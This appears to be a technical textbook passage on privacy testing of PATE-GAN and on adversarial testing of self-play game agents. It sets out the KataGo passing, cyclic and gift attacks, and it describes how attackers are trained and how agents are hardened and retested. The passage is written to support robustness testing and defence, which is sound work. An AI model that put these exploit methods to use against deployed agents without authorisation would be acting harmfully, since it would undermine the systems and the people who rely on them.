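PATE-GAN, a popular choice for tabular data, adds noise to votes instead of gradients. The developer divides the real data among several "teacher" discriminators, which vote on whether each generated record is real. A "student" discriminator trains only on generated records and the noisy results of these votes, and the generator trains against the student. Each real record belongs to one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each generated record, and the noise hides that change. The developer can therefore safely release the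 student and the generator, but not the teachers.

The privacy guarantee holds only if the code is correct. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public PATE-GAN implementations and found 19 privacy violations. Two of the six, including the one released with the original paper, had no teacher discriminators. They trained a single discriminator on all the data and didn't track the privacy budget.

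Ganev and colleagues also attacked the six implementations and found that all of them leaked more than they should have. They used the limit on true positives to infer a minimum $\varepsilon$ from an attack's results. If an attack reliably achieves 20% true positives at 1% false positives, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 20$, or about 3, even if the documentation lists a lower value.

This may help explain a worrying result in *Synth-MIA*. On the ten datasets where attacks on PATE-GAN did best, they identified an average of 19% of members with no false positives, although $\varepsilon$ was supposedly 1. Choosing the best attacks and the worst datasets inflates that figure, but Ward and colleagues had also used one of the six implementations, which had errors in how it divided the data and tracked the budget. Developers who rely on differential privacy should run this kind of test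 on their own code, training with and without an unusual record. The test can prove that something is wrong, but code that passes may still contain errors.

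## Testing a self-play agent with an opponent trained to beat it

A developer can test a game agent trained by self-play as an attacker would, by using Timbers and colleagues' approach of holding the agent fixed and training an opponent solely to beat it. Opponents trained this way have beaten Go programs that top professionals can't normally beat.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the victim.** The tester uses the exact version and settings that the developer plans to release, because an opponent that beats one version may lose to another.
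2. **Decide what the tester can access.** At a minimum, the tester can play against the victim and see its moves. A tester with more access can also query its network about any position, or read its weights. If attackers will be able to download the program, the tester should have at least as much access as they will.
3. **Train an opponent only on winning.** It gains reward for beating this victim and loses reward otherwise. It trains only on its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate the victim.
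4. **Vary the victim's thinking time.** Some programs search ahead before they move, and a weakness may disappear when they search for longer.
5. **Record the win rate and the compute spent**, then match the opponent against a weak player. If the weak player wins, the opponent is exploiting a flaw in the victim. If the opponent beats everyone, the tester has simply trained a better player.

The opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each side equally often, so the value of the game is 0. If the opponent wins a share $w$ of the games, the victim's exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. A win rate of 97.3% gives a lower bound of 0.946, where the maximum is 1.

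Developers can also repeat the test during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive versions of a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1 unit a round from a very early version and about 0.25 from later ones, so the agent became harder to exploit but could still be beaten.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots that play contact sports. Other researchers had trained the victim agents by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe the victims' moves but not their weights.

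In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while an adversary trained to beat the runner stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its observations of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

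| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's body position was therefore an input that made the runner's network choose bad movements, rather than a physical obstacle.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. But they won 30–50% of the penalty shootouts, so some of those victims were easy to beat with almost any unusual behaviour.

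The attack didn't work everywhere. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The adversary did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because its joint positions make up only 15 of the victim's inputs in that game, compared with 24 for humanoids.

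The adversaries also caused unusual activity inside the victims' networks, which a developer could monitor after release to detect attacks. In humanoid sumo, however, some normal opponents caused activity about as unusual as random opponents did, so this monitoring would sometimes flag honest players.

### Searching with the victim's own network

These robots were far from superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose a much harder target, KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, one per "visit". The researchers estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits per move.

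The adversary searches too. When it is the adversary's turn in position $x$, its search explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result after the move, $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the adversary's own network gives that move, $S$ is the number of positions already explored from a given point on, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second part is large for promising moves that the search has barely tried.

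An ordinary search chooses the other player's moves with the same formula, with the signs changed, so it assumes that the other player replies well. Wang and colleagues' search instead samples the reply from the victim's network. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo makes one particular move, and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would find the saving move and reject the trap. The adversary's search would sample the saving move only about once in 50 tries, so it would rate the trap highly.

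This requires the ability to query KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights. It also underestimates a victim that searches before moving. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

The adversary started as a small network with random parameters. It would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it first played an early version without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold (50%, later 75%), it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

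### Winning by passing

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass consecutively. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judgement, each player scores their stones on the board plus any empty area that only their stones border.

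The first adversary took one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed. The adversary also passed, which ended the game. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, KataGo's large area counted for neither player, while the adversary scored its corner.

The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one data-centre GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack failed once KataGo searched with as few as 32 visits.

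Go players objected that this was a scoring trick. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several pointed out that human players would agree the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and declare KataGo the winner. Some argued that KataGo had trained under different rules from those used in the test.

One of the researchers replied that KataGo receives the rules as an input and had trained under the rules they used. Those rules let a player leave some dead stones uncaptured, but only inside territory the opponent couldn't take even with unlimited consecutive moves, and KataGo's territory in these games wasn't that secure. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. Another commenter noted that KataGo avoids the mistake when it searches more, which it would have no reason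 to do if it were playing by other rules. The critic who received this reply withdrew the objection.

A narrower criticism still seems right for ordinary users. One commenter said that KataGo's creator, David Wu, wasn't worried because the positions are artificial and a little search fixes the problem. Wang and colleagues' better answer was to remove the trick and attack again.

### Capturing a ring of stones

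They barred KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left. The passing adversary then lost every one of 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the patched version, found a different weakness, known as the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, so KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
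3. It occupies the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it at once. KataGo loses so many stones that it can't recover.

*Game analysis*, on the researchers' website, follows one such game. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. The adversary won by 83.5 points. In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chances fell from 91% to below 1% between two of its turns, then rose above 99% again before KataGo lost the ring. Testers should record these estimates, since sudden swings can show which positions the network misjudges.

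Wu suspects that KataGo's network adds up a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information along the stones. In a ring, the information would keep circling, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. A comment in *Go has been un solved* adds that such a shortcut would work more than 99.9% of the time, so training would put little pressure on the network to replace it. The commenter was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

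The attack also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the adversary. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary used only 600 visits. With only 50 games played, the adversary's win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% with less search may be chance. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

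This adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. A company could afford that, but a hobbyist could not. Most of the compute went to games against versions of KataGo that searched a lot, which made the games slow. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs and human attackers

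Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

People had more success transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. In the game Pelrine lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program still had enough points to win. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would practically never lose. Against Leela Zero with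 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games.

Other players have since used cyclic attacks, and *Vision transformer* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs vulnerable to them. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a downloadable program and then use it on one they can't download. Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection if the model has the same weaknesses as a public one.

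### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

Tony Wang, a novice Go player on the team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

This is possible because training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo. It gives up most of the board to build a ring, which pays off only if the opponent fails to defend it. An amateur who notices the danger saves the ring and is then far ahead. Strength in Go isn't fully transitive, in other words, even near the top. (During these games, the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's replies instead of the human's. The researchers doubt that a better prediction would have changed much, because the adversaries often lost even to other versions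 of KataGo.)

Ordinary ratings would therefore never expose the weakness. A developer who chose KataGo's test opponents by rating would rank the adversary among the beginners and have no reason to try it.

### Testing with a partial view of the game

In Go, both sides see the whole board. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who see only part of the game and face several victims at once. In their main test, set in a simple two-dimensional world, the victims were predators that cooperate to catch prey controlled by the attacker.

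SUB-PLAY divides the game into cases by how many victims a prey can see at a given moment. With three predators as the victims, there are four cases, from none visible to all three. The attacker trains a separate policy for each case and switches between them during play.

Some cases are too rare to learn from. If each predator is visible 75% of the time, a prey sees all three 42% of the time and sees none only 1.6% of the time. SUB-PLAY therefore copies some recorded experience from similar cases into the training data for the rare ones. The table shows results for two prey and three predators at this level of visibility.

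| Prey | Episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scripted movement | 90.0% | 12.6 |
| Trained by self-play | 92.0% | 14.3 |
| One policy trained against these predators | 78.2% | 7.8 |
| SUB-PLAY | 57.9% | 3.1 |

Splitting the game without sharing experience was worse than not splitting it (83.0% of episodes with a catch). On average, SUB-PLAY reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of what it was against scripted prey, depending on what limited the prey's view. Performance here combines the two measures. Training the prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

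The attack still worked when the prey saw none of the predators. Much of the prey's learned strategy was to run to the edge of the map at full speed, which hardly requires seeing the predators. Ma and colleagues tested only two simple environments, so it isn't clear how well the method would find subtler weaknesses, such as KataGo's weakness with rings of stones. Their results do show that the test is worth running even when the opponent has only a partial view.

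### When the trained opponent never wins

Suppose the victim loses none of 100 test games. If its true loss rate against this opponent were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the loss rate is below about 3%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 games without a loss.

Playing more games against one adversary doesn't rule out a better one. The patched KataGo won 1,000 straight games against the passing adversary, which puts its loss rate against that adversary below about 0.3%. The cyclic adversary then won all 1,048 games against the same patched program playing without search.

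Stopping the adversary's training too early can be just as misleading. After around 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the cyclic adversary regularly beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. A tester who had stopped there would have concluded that search protected KataGo from the attack.

One precaution is to train several opponents by different methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained three against each victim and reported the result of the most successful, though it notes that even this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the tester picks the best of several opponents, that opponent should play a fresh set of games for the final figure, since its results in the first set may overstate its strength. Another precaution is to try the method on an older agent with a known weakness. If the attack doesn't find that weakness,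 its failure against the new agent is little evidence that the new agent is secure.

The test report should state the opponent's access and training compute, the victim's thinking time, and the number of games. A buyer can judge roughly how much effort the agent has withstood from "no losses in 3,000 games to an opponent trained with 5% of the victim's compute", but not from "unbeaten".

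## Hardening a self-play agent and testing it again

When a trained opponent finds a weakness in a game agent, the obvious fix is to train the agent on games that contain the attack. This usually stops that attack, but checking whether the agent can resist new ones requires training a new attacker against it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of KataGo's stones. All three failed against new attackers. Go ought to be an easy case, because the programs are far stronger than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn how to save the ring.

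Tseng and colleagues judge an agent by three standards. It is human-robust if it never loses a game that an ordinary player would reliably have won by taking over at the right moment. Its training-compute robustness is how much compute it takes to train an opponent that beats it. Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly its results improve as it searches for longer.

The second standard has an upper limit. A copy of the agent wins half its games against the original, so reaching a 50% win rate never requires more compute than the developer used. An attack is therefore informative when it uses much less compute than that or wins much more often.

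### Starting self-play from attack positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already begun using the first defence. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its training data includes what happens to the ring. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples.

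After a year of this, the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then continued training it against the hardened program, and its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They do not report the search setting for the 92% figure. In their detailed results, an adapted attacker won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 27% at 65,536. The attacker still captured rings, but nearly always with the same arrangement of stones inside.

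In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker further, against KataGo's May 2024 network. The attacker learned to build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. The attacker was still improving when they stopped the run to save money.

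KataGo also began releasing larger, stronger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings. This one found an unrelated weakness, which involves the superko rule. To prevent endless games, the rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The attack works like this:

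1. The adversary has a group of stones in KataGo's territory that KataGo could capture with correct play.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo gains nothing from this.
3. The adversary takes the two stones. KataGo now needs to capture one stone in return, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its extra turn to make the doomed group permanently safe.

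*Positional adversarial training*, on the researchers' website, follows one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which was harmless at that point. By move 263, the adversary had arranged its stones so that another such gift would save a whole group, and KataGo made that mistake at move 344. It made another gift on the other side of the board at move 366, which decided the game.

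The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would be pointless even without them.

This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the victim's compute, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows. Pelrine, who had beaten other programs with the cyclic attack, reproduced the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

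It isn't clear how widespread the weakness is. The attacker never beat KataGo's 2022 network, even at 4 visits, but Wu found that older networks also misjudge positions from these games. The attack may have become too specialized to work on them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence repeats the contest. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
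2. Freeze the victim and train the attacker further, until it wins most games at a chosen search setting or the compute budget runs out.

The ordinary games preserve the victim's general strength. They also produce training data from both sides of the board, so the other 18% of games supply only about 10% of the data.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary. The victims soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits and kept beating the earlier attackers. But they rarely won 100% of games, even against opponents that play Go badly.

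The ninth attacker, which no later victim trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the final victim, counting all the rounds that went into both.

Two more attackers trained against the final victim without playing the intermediate ones. One leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the ring. KataGo connects the ring instead of capturing a stone, and loses the whole ring on the next move. With under 5% of the victim's compute, this attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 visits. The other attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

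A developer could easily stop hardening an agent too soon. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attackers did badly once the victim searched a little, which looks like a successful defence. But the ninth attacker later beat all those victims, even when they searched a lot. The earlier attackers had probably settled on poor strategies, or had too little training to find better ones.

The defence also made the agent somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though still superhuman. The final victim lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and its Elo rating (a measure of strength based on match results) was 107 points lower.

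### A different kind of network

The third defence uses a vision transformer to test Wu's explanation for the weakness, which is that the network misjudges rings because it passes information from stone to stone. If this is correct, the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. A vision transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board in a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

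Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch by self-play. It beat Go professionals in two of three games, one of them after the professional agreed to avoid an opening that the program handled badly. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

Without any extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of training against it, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training used a large amount of compute compared with the 563 GPU-days spent on the new program, so the result isn't evidence that the attack needs little compute, but it does rule out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness.

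The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, where rings are smaller and should be easier to assess. This is evidence against the idea that its 16 layers were too few to assess a whole ring. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers set up a ring position that black was winning, and the program gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for white fell to 1.7%. A much deeper transformer or some other design might still solve the problem.

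Tseng and colleagues are left suspecting self-play itself, because an agent that only plays an equally strong copy with the same blind spots has little reason to explore unusual positions. The evidence fits this explanation, but they didn't train a program by another method for comparison.

### What hardening gained

The next table compares the attacks. The last column gives the attacker's total compute as a share of the victim's, including whatever training the attacker inherited from earlier versions. (Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's own compute is higher than the one in the original attack paper, which is why the original adversary appears here with 10% instead of 14%.)

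| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Seeded self-play, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded self-play, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
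| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

Hardening made the attacks less reliable, especially when the victim searched for longer. The nine rounds also increased the compute needed to train a strong attacker. The gain is doubtful at low search settings, because the 81% attacker was already winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

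Human attackers also had more trouble at first. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the adapted cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the successful game, the last threat against the ring was also a valuable capture elsewhere, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. With the bigger ring, Pelrine beat the same network on the third attempt, even at 4,096 visits.

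The defences generalized poorly because the networks didn't learn what the different rings have in common. Over the nine rounds, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To a person these are all the same trick, and all can be countered by capturing the stones inside before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the victims' internal representations didn't carry over smoothly from one variant to the next, so each variant needed its own training examples.

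Attacks carried over better than defences did. The ninth attacker had never played the December 2023 network, yet won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 visits.

Producing enough example attacks takes a lot of compute. The nine rounds took 282 GPU-days of training for the victims and 5,114 for the attackers, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less compute, since training on any fixed attack takes little.

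### Training against a population

One way to get more variety is to train against a population of opponents, as OpenAI did with its pool of defenders for GPT-Red. Tseng and colleagues call this approach promising, citing Czempin and Gleave's 2022 paper *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* among others, but they didn't try it on Go.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, describes three common versions. They differ in how they choose the mixture of earlier opponents for each new policy:

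- Fictitious self-play gives every earlier opponent the same weight.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) play all the policies against each other, put the average results in a table, and use the equilibrium of that table as the mixture.
- League training, which the AlphaStar program used for the video game StarCraft II, adds specialists. Main agents train against themselves and everyone earlier, "main exploiters" train to beat the main agents, and "league exploiters" train to beat the whole pool.

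Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. In PSRO's table, paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best response is scissors, which PSRO adds to the pool immediately. In fictitious self-play, the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again, so the method needs at least one more round to discover scissors.

Ding tested these methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II, in an experiment first published in 2024. Ding froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent to beat it. Each cell in the table gives separate figures for agents that play on the left and right of the screen.

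| Training method | Elo rating | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only against the game's built-in player | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning side by side | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The new opponent beat every agent at least 88% of the time, and most of the differences between the methods are no larger than the variation between runs. The agents' ratings differ much more. The league's left-side agent was rated about 600 points above the one from fictitious self-play, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 97% against it, but a trained opponent beat both nearly every time. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple strategy of blocking and well-timed low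 kicks.

Populations may still be useful. League training used over 600 million steps, which is few for a game with so many possible strategies, and a larger population might do better. But a high rating within the population can't replace testing against a new attacker.

A trained opponent doesn't always win. Ding also developed Nash-DQN, which looks for an equilibrium at every step of the game instead of mixing whole strategies. Its network estimates $Q(s,a,b)$, the expected return when the agent makes move $a$ and the opponent makes move $b$ in situation $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

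$$r + \gamma \max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mu^\top Q(s', \cdot, \cdot)\, \nu$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two players' mixtures of moves. The agent therefore values each situation on the assumption that its opponent will play as well as possible from there.

In five of six simpler video games, including Pong and Boxing, newly trained opponents couldn't gain an advantage over Nash-DQN. They did gain an advantage over ordinary self-play, fictitious self-play and PSRO in at least five of the six. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. Hiding works against opponents that never find the agent, but the trained opponent soon learned to reach and hit it.

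Ding reported only the best run for each method and cut games off after 300 steps. When the new opponents trained five times as long, Nash-DQN still did well in four of the five games Ding retested, but not in Double Dunk. Nash-DQN has to estimate a value for every pair of moves, so it suits games with few moves better than games with many.

### Keeping self-play from cycling

Another approach changes the learning rule so that training settles down instead of circling the equilibrium. One way to do this is to pull the policy towards a reference policy after each step. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, uses a snapshot of its own policy and replaces it periodically. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, uses a running average of the agent's past policies instead:

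$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \beta)\, x_{t+\frac{1}{2}} + \beta\, \bar{x}_t$$

Here $x_{t+\frac{1}{2}}$ is the policy after an ordinary learning step, $\bar{x}_t$ is the running average, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is pulled toward that average. In the earlier example with $f(x,y) = xy$, each step multiplied the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.005. With a $\beta$ of 0.02 and an average close to the equilibrium, the factor is about 0.98 × 1.005, or 0.985, so the policies spiral toward the equilibrium.

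A reference that is too far out of date can also do damage, because it pulls the agent back to an old policy that opponents can easily exploit. A snapshot that the developer replaces every 200 steps is 100 steps old on average but 200 at worst, while a running average can stay about 100 steps behind throughout. In Savcı's tests with these settings, training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the snapshot and in none with the running average.

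This makes GARIP a safer default, but not a stronger method. Replacing the snapshot every 100 steps should remove the difference. Over all the settings tested, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable, and their best results were equally good. Savcı proves convergence only for policies that start near the equilibrium, and found that too strong a pull can stop training before the policy reaches it.

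GARIP helps only in games where plain self-play goes in cycles. Cycling may not be KataGo's main problem, because the hardened victims beat all the earlier attackers and still misjudged new kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that DeepNash's method or PSRO might discover such attacks automatically during training, but this needs testing.

### A procedure for hardening and retesting

1. Train the agent on the known attack, along with enough ordinary games to preserve its strength. Keep a few variants of the attack out of training. If the agent still loses to them, it has learned the examples and not the general idea.
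2. Test the hardened agent with at least two new attackers, one trained from the strongest old attacker and one from an early checkpoint or from scratch. The old attacker will probably find a variant of the same weakness, while the other has a better chance of finding something new.
3. Look at how the attackers win. The gift attacker went through a phase of dragging out its games until they reached the move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. This happened in 59% of games until Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses.
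4. Record two costs for each attack, one for training from scratch and another for adapting an attacker that is already public. For KataGo's May 2024 network, these were 9% and 0.7% of the victim's compute.

More rounds of hardening and testing make sense if each new attack takes clearly more effort than the last and wins less often. If the attackers keep winning with small variations on one idea, another round will probably just turn up one more variation. The developer should then broaden the training by using several attackers from different starting points or a population method.

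If a successful attack still takes few resources compared with what an attacker could gain, the developer has to limit how people use the agent. Requiring at least 4,096 visits per move would have nearly stopped both new attackers in the nine-round experiment, but not the ninth attacker. Limiting queries to the network would make attackers harder to train, because Tseng and colleagues' method queries it constantly, but it wouldn't have stopped Pelrine, who learned the attacks by studying records of earlier games.
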